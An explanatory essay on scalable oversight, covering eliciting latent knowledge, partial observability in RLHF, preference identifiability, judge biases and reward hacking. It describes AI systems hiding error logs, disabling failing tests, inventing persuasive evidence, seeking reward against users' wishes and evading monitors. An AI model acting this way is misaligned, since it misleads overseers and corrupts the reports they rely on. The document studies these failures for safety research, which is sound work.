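|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it behind a faked video | "No" | "Yes, it's there" | None |

The training set leaves out the cases in the bottom row because nobody could label them reliably. The two reporters give identical answers to everything else, so they have the same loss. If a person did label such a case, they would say "yes", and the human simulator would then have the lower loss.

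The same problem could arise with a coding agent. Suppose it switches off a failing test, and the reviewer sees only a report that all tests passed. The agent's internal state may well reflect what it did, but a question-answering model trained on reviewers' conclusions could learn to answer that the code is fine.

### Attempts to break the tie

One way to separate the two reporters is to find cases that fool an observer but still have reliable labels. Christiano and colleagues propose asking a trusted person to run the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label what really happened. For example, the camera's software might have 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. If that trusted person exploits number 9 and an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, the observer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator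 gives the right one.

Unfortunately, a third kind of reporter also gets it right. It reasons with human concepts but more thoroughly than any one person, so it checks all 100 weaknesses and finds number 9. It would do as well in training as the direct translator, but it would still miss an attack that depends on something no human understands, such as an unknown way of corrupting the computer's memory through the physics of its transistors. Better labels expose more of a reviewer's mistakes, but only the ones somebody can check.

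Another idea is to penalise complexity. If a direct translator and a human simulator fit the data equally well, the penalty should favour the translator as long as the predictor is simple enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to ours. As the predictor gets more elaborate, that mapping grows while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so past some point the simulator is simpler. For example, if the predictor represents the world as atoms and fields, even finding the people in a room might take a very complicated translation.

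A penalty on computing time works somewhat better. A translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what happened, while the human simulator has to work it out from the video. Christiano and colleagues could defeat this idea only by assuming that the training questions don't require very difficult reasoning, and they left open whether a clever choice of questions could make it work.

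In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, several entrants suggested an additional reward (a *regulariser*) for reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The same video could come from two situations, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. The direct translator's answer changes between them because the predictor's internal state differs, while the human simulator gives the same answer in both because it depends only on the video.

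A reporter can earn this reward without being truthful. Suppose a person who saw the video would think there was a 90% chance the diamond was safe. The reporter can treat the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number computers use to generate random-looking choices. It then answers "safe" for about nine in ten of the possible states and "stolen" for the rest. Its answers depend heavily on the internal state, but they vary in ways unrelated to where the diamond is. If imitating a person is much simpler than translating, then imitating a person and adding this trick is still simpler than translating.

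Some entrants tried to close the loophole by requiring that the answers be useful to a second AI system, for example by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. ARC replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of wording, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. The second system could decode this information while the people reading the answers learned nothing from it.

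Other proposals relied on a series of increasingly careful overseers. Developers could train a model on verdicts from all of them and hope that it extends the trend to the truth. ARC objected that the model might extend it only to an even more careful overseer who can still be fooled. Labelling each verdict with the quality of the oversight behind it doesn't remove the problem. The model might learn how the actual data was produced at each level of quality, and its answers for a level that never occurred could then be almost anything.

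*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revives this approach for language models. During training, the method tells the model how good the oversight is, across a range of levels. In deployment, it aims to elicit the model's idea of an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection also applies here, because no training example comes from an ideal evaluator. Only experiments can show whether today's language models extrapolate to one better than ARC's worst case assumes. They may, because their training data includes a lot of text about what careful and careless judges get wrong.

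### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The vault story leaves open which reporter training would produce. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) reach a firmer conclusion by assuming that training succeeds completely. They give the reward model unlimited comparisons and train the policy until no other policy would score higher. The evaluator is competent and has steady values, but sees only a log of what the AI system did.

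The evaluator reads the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the log by the average value of the possibilities. If s is what happened, O(s) is the log it leaves, G(s) is its true value, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the evaluator's belief that s′ happened, then the apparent value is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over every s′ the evaluator considers possible. Standard RLHF takes it for granted that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore learns G_obs (up to a constant that doesn't matter) and treats it as G, and the policy learns to do whatever looks best.

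One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software. It has already installed the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. If the agent tries, it can also add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. The command doesn't change the score if the installation succeeds, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

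If the agent fails and hides the errors, the log looks the same as if it had stopped, so the evaluator has to guess which happened. The table gives the average value of each choice in two versions of the task. In the first, half of all attempts succeed, and an evaluator who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. In the second, only 10% of attempts succeed, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

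| What the agent does next | Version 1: actual | Version 1: apparent | Version 2: actual | Version 2: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to install, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries to install, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first version, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors. With these numbers, though, hiding errors looks better than logging them as long as the evaluator's suspicion is below 83%, because when a failure is hidden, the evaluator gives the agent some credit for perhaps not having tried. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent leads the evaluator to overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would, and looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

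In the second version, the agent should stop because the installation will almost certainly fail. But a suspicious evaluator would take its silence for a cover-up, so the agent looks best if it tries anyway and leaves a full log. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse work so that the evaluator underestimates it less. A more familiar case would be an AI system that fills its answers with evidence nobody asked for, at the expense of the task.

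Lang and colleagues trained a small learning program on the choices of a simulated evaluator. As the theory predicts, the program hid errors in the first version, and in the second it made the attempt that was bound to fail.

They also proved that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the best policy and the best-looking policy are different, provided that the same events always leave the same log. The difference between a policy's apparent and actual value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. Switching from the best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the actual value. The difference therefore grows, which means that overestimation has gone up, underestimation has gone down, or both.

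An evaluator who knew exactly what the agent tends to do, and reasoned perfectly about it, would not be fooled. If the agent always hid its errors, this evaluator would correctly value the hiding policy at 3.0. Lang and colleagues regard such an evaluator as unrealistic. For example, a reviewer who judges an AI system by last month's behaviour will have the wrong suspicions after the next round of training.

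Developers might instead try to correct for the evaluator's beliefs. If they knew how suspicious the evaluator was, they could infer the values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests in which ordinary training had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. The exception was the first version of the CUDA task. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings depend only on an average of the values of those two outcomes. A reward function that gives an enormous value to success with errors hidden, and offsets it with a very low value for success without hiding them, fits every rating. A policy trained on it would still hide errors. The second version contains the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed their success there to luck.

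Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the correction less demanding. They ask which features the evaluator thinks are present, rather than what probability the evaluator assigns to every possible course of events, which nobody could write down. In a well-known early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew about this misunderstanding could treat the praise as approval of grasping rather than of what the hand actually did. The ambiguity in the feedback disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent such beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

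### Whether training finds the bad solution

The vault argument shows that a human simulator would fit the training data, but not that gradient descent would find one. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely, because they want a method that works for AI systems of any ability. By that standard, a method that succeeds 99 times in 100 still fails. Christiano put the chance that a solution of this kind exists at about 50%. People who are optimistic about what will happen in practice may simply expect training on easy questions to lead to truthful answers on hard ones.

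The phrase "human simulator" can also suggest the wrong cause. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the problem is a reporter that works out answers on its own when it should read them from the predictor, not one that wants to look good to people. A reporter trained on questions that people can answer, with no labelling errors, might learn to reason in good faith, about as well as a person does. It would then fail on harder questions because nothing in its training taught it to answer them. A reporter that used quite different concepts instead of imitating human reasoning could have the same limits.

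This explains the case with perfect labels better than it explains the 30 long code changes. With perfect labels, nothing rewards a reporter for agreeing with people when they are wrong. In the code changes, training rewards copying the reviewer, and the essay acknowledges that human biases in the data make a model more likely to learn to predict what people think. The two problems also produce different errors. A reporter that relies on its own limited reasoning will do badly on hard questions, including ones where no reviewer has a settled opinion. A model that copies the reviewer will also get easy questions wrong if the reviewer reliably does. Cleaner labels would fix the copying but not the limited reasoning.

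Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that it's unclear whether scaling up current methods would make models robustly seek reward. Such models would act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. He thinks recent evidence has made this look more likely, and that developers have only crude tools for controlling how a model behaves outside the situations it was trained on. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

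Christiano sorts most current alignment research into three kinds. Some researchers adjust the details of training to influence how a model behaves in new situations. This relies on those details making a difference, and it could fail if every powerful model ends up seeking reward anyway. Others try to prevent malicious behaviour, for example by monitoring models, but monitoring could fail once people can't recognise such behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. A third group works on detecting misalignment, which doesn't provide a way to fix it. ARC is instead trying to explain, from a network's internal calculations, why it does well in training. It would use that explanation to predict what the network will do elsewhere, and then train against the predicted behaviour. If a reporter was truthful only in situations like those in its training set, this training would penalise it for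 the lies it would tell in others.

Christiano gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. In the discussion below his essay, he says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies. ARC's recent work includes a public contest to improve methods for estimating what small networks with random parameters will output.

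Even a complete explanation might not reveal the truth about the diamond. Christiano expects that people could use one to estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something badly wrong, and that the estimate would jump if a model began trying to seize control. But the estimate would stay low if the model could do this in a way no investigation would uncover. Christiano says closing this gap will take further work on how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

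## What preference data can and cannot reveal about quality

ARC hopes to find the missing truth inside the network. It would be much easier if the ratings already contained it, and a statistician with enough comparisons could separate an answer's quality from the judges' tastes. Whether this is possible is a question of *identification*. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, plus some stated assumptions, would be enough to recover it. If it isn't identified, collecting more of the same data won't help.

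### Predicting choices nobody has made

A reward model has to score answers that no reviewer has seen. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar treat each pair of answers as a treatment and the reviewer's choice as its result. The data don't show what each reviewer would have chosen for the pairs they never saw, and three assumptions fill the gap.

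The first assumption, *consistency*, is that the recorded choice is the one this reviewer would make for that pair. It would fail if choices also depended on what the reviewer had rated a minute earlier. The second, *no unobserved confounding*, is that the pairs people see are unrelated to what they would choose. The third, *positivity*, is a version of the overlap assumption and requires that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

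Let L be 1 if the reviewer picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. Under these assumptions,

average potential choice for a pair = average recorded L among people who saw that pair

Running the sigmoid function backwards turns this average into a difference between two rewards.

Positivity is unrealistic if taken literally, since almost every piece of text is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with the weaker assumptions that rewards depend only on a limited set of features, such as correctness, tone and length, and that every combination of those features can occur. People's choices about other answers with the same features can then be used to predict how much they would like a new one. But some combinations are rare. Complete answers are seldom short, for example, so the data contain little evidence about how much people would like an answer that is both complete and short.

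The assumption of no confounding easily fails when people rate answers to their own questions. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like technical detail more than most people do. Their expertise affects both the answers they receive and the ones they prefer. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that jargon suits those topics, even though a worried patient asking the same question might hate it.

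Assigning prompts at random would remove this confounding but not the disagreement. Suppose experts pick the technical answer 90% of the time, and an equal number of lay readers pick it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 50%, so the reward model scores the two answers equally, even though each group strongly prefers one of them. *PEBS* (2026) makes a similar point about ratings from 0 to 100. Raters use the scale differently, so a model trained on their pooled ratings fits an average that matches no real rater.

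Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset of comparisons to measure the effect of confounding. Some reviewers judged answers for helpfulness and tended to write requests for assistance, while others judged harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. In the original data, the reviewer's goal therefore always matches the type of prompt. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which of two replies to a harmful prompt is more helpful.

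With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. The share of cases in which the reviewer's goal matched the prompt type ranged from 50% to 100% across the sets. They gave every reward model the reviewer's goal but not the prompt type. The basic model took the text and the goal together as input. An "adversarial" model had a separate output for each goal and a second network trained to predict the goal from the model's internal representation of the text. Training changed that representation to make the prediction fail, so that the model would rely less on the prompt type.

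| Goal matched prompt type in training | Basic model, matched test cases | Basic model, mismatched | Adversarial model, matched | Adversarial model, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. As the confounding grew, both models did better on the kind of case they had trained on and worse on the other kind. A developer who tested only on matched cases would therefore have thought the models were improving. The adversarial design helped when the training data contained some mismatched cases, but it did slightly worse than the basic model when there were none. Real developers face a harder problem because they usually don't know what goal each user has in mind.

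Strong correlations can cause problems even without confounding. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which an AI grader had scored answers for truthfulness and instruction-following, so even the "truthfulness" scores are judgments. They simulated a reviewer whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained reward models on 15,000 of this reviewer's choices. The models were given only the text and the choices.

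When truthfulness and instruction-following were uncorrelated in training, the model was right on 64.5% of test pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. At a correlation of 0.9, its accuracy on these pairs fell to 57.8%, while its accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. Only pairs where the two features conflict show how the reviewer weighs them. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which drops from 50% to 14% as ρ rises from 0 to 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so a high correlation is realistic. More data would eventually help in this case, because some conflicts do occur.

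### Quality plus taste

If all of these assumptions held and the data were unlimited, a developer would know exactly how much more the judge likes one answer than another, but not how much of that difference is due to quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons alone can't separate quality from the other reasons for the judge's preference. They studied language models acting as judges, but the same algebra applies to people.

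Give each answer a quality t and a fixed feature x, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge adds a bonus of c points for elaboration. The Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(t(a) − t(b) + c × (x(a) − x(b)))

An obvious way to "debias" the judge is to estimate the t's and c together, then rank the answers by t. But choose any number d, add d × x to every answer's quality, and reduce the bonus to c − d. The expression inside the sigmoid is now

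[t(a) + d × x(a)] − [t(b) + d × x(b)] + (c − d) × (x(a) − x(b))

The terms containing d cancel, leaving the original expression. Every predicted probability is unchanged, so the two sets of numbers fit any data equally well. The comparisons reveal only the sum t + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality.

Suppose a judge prefers elaborate answer B to terse answer A 73% of the time. That corresponds to a one-point lead for B, which has many possible explanations.

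| Explanation | Quality of A | Quality of B | Bonus for elaboration | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| They are equally good | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B is much worse | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Adding a third answer doesn't help show which row is right. Suppose terse answer C loses to A 73% of the time. Since neither gets the bonus, C's quality must be 1 in all three rows. B should then beat C 88% of the time in every row, so comparing B with C doesn't distinguish the rows either. More comparisons can rank the terse answers against each other, and the elaborate ones against each other, as precisely as you like, but they can't show how much of the gap between the two groups comes from quality rather than the bonus.

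A judge's preference for whichever answer appears first is easier to measure than a preference for elaboration. The evaluator can show the same pair in both orders, and if the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, quality can't be the reason. The evaluator can't run a similar test for elaboration when each answer exists in only one version. Xu and colleagues could estimate the judge's preference for elaboration from comparisons only by writing the same content in both terse and elaborate forms.

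They also checked the result on 48 pools of answers compared by four real judges. For each pool, they set the bonus to various values within one point of their estimate, refitted everything else, and measured how much worse the model explained the verdicts. The fit was unchanged to four decimal places in every pool. The algebra guarantees this, so the pools are a check on the calculation and not further evidence about judges. The pools still illustrate that more data doesn't help determine the bonus, since the largest had 6,320 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest, and gave the same result.

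Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that if a judge favours long answers and there are no unbiased human labels, judging more examples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, for models that learn both a reward and its uncertainty, doubling every reward and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. It proposes adding information about single answers, namely how likely each one is to exceed two fixed thresholds.

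Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem would not surprise specialists in psychological testing, who have long known about this kind of ambiguity. They object that people who debias AI judges report the result as though the data had determined it.

### What a "debiased" score means

The software still produces a single set of scores. It does so because it includes a *prior*, a built-in preference for quality scores and bonuses close to zero. When many explanations fit the comparisons equally well, the prior chooses among them. If the prior on the bonus is weak, the choice is approximately

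estimated bonus = covariance of apparent quality and x / variance of x

For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer is elaborate, the estimated bias is the average apparent quality of the elaborate answers minus that of the terse ones. If the elaborate answers average 3 points and the terse ones average 2, the program counts the whole point as bias and subtracts it from every elaborate answer, even if the elaborate answers really are a point better. A "debiased" score therefore estimates quality on the assumption that elaborate and terse answers are equally good on average.

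Xu and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using simulated judges whose biases they knew. As the true correlation between quality and elaboration rose, the correction helped less and eventually did harm. The correlation at which it became harmful ranged from 0.22 with a weak bias of 0.5 points to 0.60 with a bias of 3 points, where there was more error to remove. This threshold also rose with the number of answers in the pool. There is no general threshold, and a developer can't calculate the correlation without already knowing the quality of the answers. Xu and colleagues suggest first checking the correction against a small set of trusted labels.

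Correcting a judge that has no bias also has a downside. In another simulation, the task was to find the best answers in a pool. The uncorrected scores identified 86% of them, and the corrected scores identified 79%.

The LLMBar benchmark includes pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. In one group of these, the judge GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, whereas the human labels favoured it only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. Among LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the judge and the human labels favoured longer answers about equally often, the correction made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues fitted the correction to the human labels, so the result shows that the judge's preference for longer answers was a mistake on those pairs. It does not show that comparisons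 alone could have revealed the mistake.

On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to score higher. With a length correction estimated from comparisons alone, the share of top summaries found fell from 52% to 43%. The correction also slightly worsened results on a third dataset, Nectar, but the reference rankings there came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 favors detail regardless of quality, the correction may only have reduced agreement with another biased judge.

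Developers can also overcorrect when they try to remove a reward model's preference for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took correct solutions to school maths problems and had a language model pad them from about 170 words to about 480. They checked how often five reward models still preferred the correct solution to a wrong one of ordinary length. An older model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove this preference, had the opposite bias and more often picked the wrong solution when the correct one was long.

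The bias towards agreeing with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The five models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers tried to remove the part of each model's internal state that represented agreement, but this also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement, like length, is sometimes a legitimate sign of quality.

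### Fifteen judges and the Moon

Xu and colleagues measured how much elaboration sways real judges by using answers whose quality they controlled. Each answer contained six statements about the Moon, drawn from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half of the answers, every statement had an authoritative-sounding clause that added no information. Each pool of 30 answers included exactly five that were fully correct. The judges compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers checked how many of those five ranked at the top.

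The extra clauses were assigned almost independently of quality, so the assumption behind the correction was true by design. The estimated bonuses still depend partly on the prior, so they are more useful for comparing judges than as absolute measurements.

| Judges | Estimated bonus for elaboration | Best five found, uncorrected | Best five found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheap but competent models | 0.98 to 1.78 | 50–80% | 76–100% |
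| Nine frontier or nearly neutral models | −0.50 to 0.63 | 86–100% | 87–100% |
| One very weak model | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |

The bias was strong in the cheap judges and nearly absent in the best ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest bonus, 1.78, compared with 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. A few capable models had moderate bonuses, such as 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but still found all five of the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred terse answers, and correcting for this did more harm than good.

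Some of these results rest on very little data. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one pool. Among the five cheap judges, only Llama and Qwen had enough pools (ten each) to be tested for significance individually, and both results were significant. The Moon is also an easy subject for a frontier model, which can recognise a false statement about it whatever the style. The same model may rely more on style when it can't check the facts, which is often the case when it reviews a large code change.

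In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time the content was equal but marked answers down for obvious filler, so the cheap judges were not simply rewarding length. The usual precaution of showing each pair in both orders and taking a majority vote didn't help. The five cheap judges found an average of 61% of the best answers with or without it, because swapping the order cancels only the preference for a position.

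### Confident mistakes

Human raters can give too little weight to factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from several language models and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

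Asking directly about facts didn't solve the problem. The researchers instructed the models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They hid these instructions from the crowdworkers and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

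| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' sample covered five styles, so each of their percentages comes from about 15 errors at most, and they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. The gap is still large. In the proof's terms, assertiveness is a feature that earns a bonus, and the crowdworkers awarded it even when asked only whether the answer was true.

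Raters also let one fault affect how they judge other qualities. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different prompt, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant but also rated it as less factual. The researchers suspect that people form a quick overall impression and then look for errors that match it. The separate scores on a detailed rating form may therefore repeat a single judgment.

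Reward models can have the same bias toward confident answers. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, five reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests automated judges in a similar way, for example with an answer that calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death.

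### Recognising the annotator

Taste also varies between people, and a model can learn to identify whose work it is given. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the questions or sentences. A few people wrote most of the examples, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

Adding each writer's ID to the input raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%. Accuracy also rose on the other two datasets, though on one of them the gain could have been chance. An ID gives no information about science, so the model must have been using something about the writer's habits. The ID was often unnecessary, because the model could recognise some of the most prolific writers from their text alone.

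This knowledge didn't transfer to new writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by writers absent from the training data than on a random test set of the same size. Those writers might have asked harder questions, so Geva and colleagues also tested the most prolific writers by moving 10% to 30% of each one's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points in two of the three datasets, which difficulty alone would not explain. The change was marginal in MNLI, the largest dataset, perhaps because more people wrote its examples and the examples were spread more evenly among them.

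Chatbot users usually write the prompts for the answers they rate, which gives a reward model more clues to who they are than a button click alone would. The model could recognise an expert from the phrasing of the question and then predict what that expert likes, which is the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on people whose work was not in the training set, and a team with review logs could do the same by holding out a few reviewers.

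More recent work tries to use differences between annotators instead of averaging them away. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains models to reproduce how individual annotators label pairs of sentences and explain their labels. Training on the contrasts between annotators made the explanations easier to attribute to the right person while keeping label accuracy competitive. Each of its two datasets had only four annotators, with hundreds of training examples from each, far more than most people who rate a chatbot's answers provide.

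## What happens when a policy is trained on predicted approval

Since comparisons alone can't separate quality from a judge's tastes, a reward model trained on them learns a mixture of the two. This does little harm while the reward model only scores existing answers, because its mistakes don't affect which answers are produced. It becomes a problem when developers use the scores to choose outputs or train a policy, because both processes favor the highest-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates.

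### How the search finds the mistakes

Suppose a coding model writes drafts of which 80% work. A reward model gives every working draft 7 points and most broken ones 3, but 2% of all drafts are broken in a way that gets 9. By ordinary standards this is a decent reward model, since it scores a working draft above a broken one 90% of the time.

Now the system writes several drafts and submits the one with the highest score.

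| Drafts written | Average score of the chosen draft | Chosen draft works | Chosen draft is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 80% | 2% |
| 3 | 7.1 | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 82% | 18% |
| 50 | 8.3 | 36% | 64% |

With n drafts, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.98^n, and if there is one, it is always selected. The first few extra drafts help because they make it unlikely that every draft is obviously broken. After that, adding drafts mostly raises the chance of an overrated one. The score rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only the score would keep adding drafts.

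Training has a similar effect, except that it changes what the policy writes in the first place. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the penalty has weight β, the best possible policy produces each output with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score / β)

In the example, with a penalty of β = 1, overrated drafts grow from 2% to 16% of what the policy writes, while the share that work rises slightly, to 84%. With β halved to 0.5, 58% of the drafts are overrated and only 42% work. The penalty limits how far the policy moves toward high-scoring drafts, whether or not they deserve their scores.

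A policy can learn to win approval without modeling its judge. If training rewards a certain kind of draft, the policy writes more drafts of that kind out of habit. A more sophisticated policy might learn what its judge believes and work out what would satisfy that judge. These two policies are hard to tell apart while the judge stays the same. If the judge changed, the first would keep its habit, at least until further training, while the second would adapt. Most experiments so far were designed to test whether approval and correctness diverge, so they give only indirect evidence about whether a policy has learned a habit or a model of its judge.

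### More approval, hardly more correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured human approval separately from correctness. In the first of two tasks, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithm problem. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

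The researchers knew the right answers because several readers without a time limit had settled the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. This crude substitute correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

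| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, unhurried evaluators | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. In the first row, people were wrong more often than chance. The reward in that row came from evaluators who had taken their time, so careful labeling did not prevent errors by the people who judged the results in a hurry.

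The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers still made more mistakes than before the model's training, as did more than 70% of the readers in each reading experiment.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models did become more correct, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is the study's best evidence that the flawed reward caused the damage, because the same training method worked with a better reward.

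Three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length carefully, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. People with an hour would presumably have caught more. The result therefore applies to hurried review, which is how many people review AI output at work.

A habit seems enough to explain what the models learned. The trained reading models argued more consistently for their wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, which would impress almost any reader. The programming results are slightly more suggestive of prediction. Wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen those tests, and Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict them. But a program written to handle two simple inputs will probably handle other simple inputs too, whoever writes them.

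The researchers also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on these models, although a similar detector had been almost perfect (an AUC of 0.993) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. These models may have had no internal sign of misleading anyone, which would fit the behaviour being a habit, or they may have had one that this detector wasn't built to find. They also had only about 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what today's largest models would learn.

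### Training against a better judge

AI graders don't tire, and they can spend longer on each answer than most people would. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders that reason before they score are safer to train against. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, their "gold-standard" judge, score answers from 0 to 9, and used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges. Some of these gave a score straight away, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

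The researchers then trained three small chat models against these judges and had the gold-standard judge score the results. Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell, much like the share of working drafts in the earlier example. A larger training judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but no size prevented the fall, and neither did adding a Kullback-Leibler penalty.

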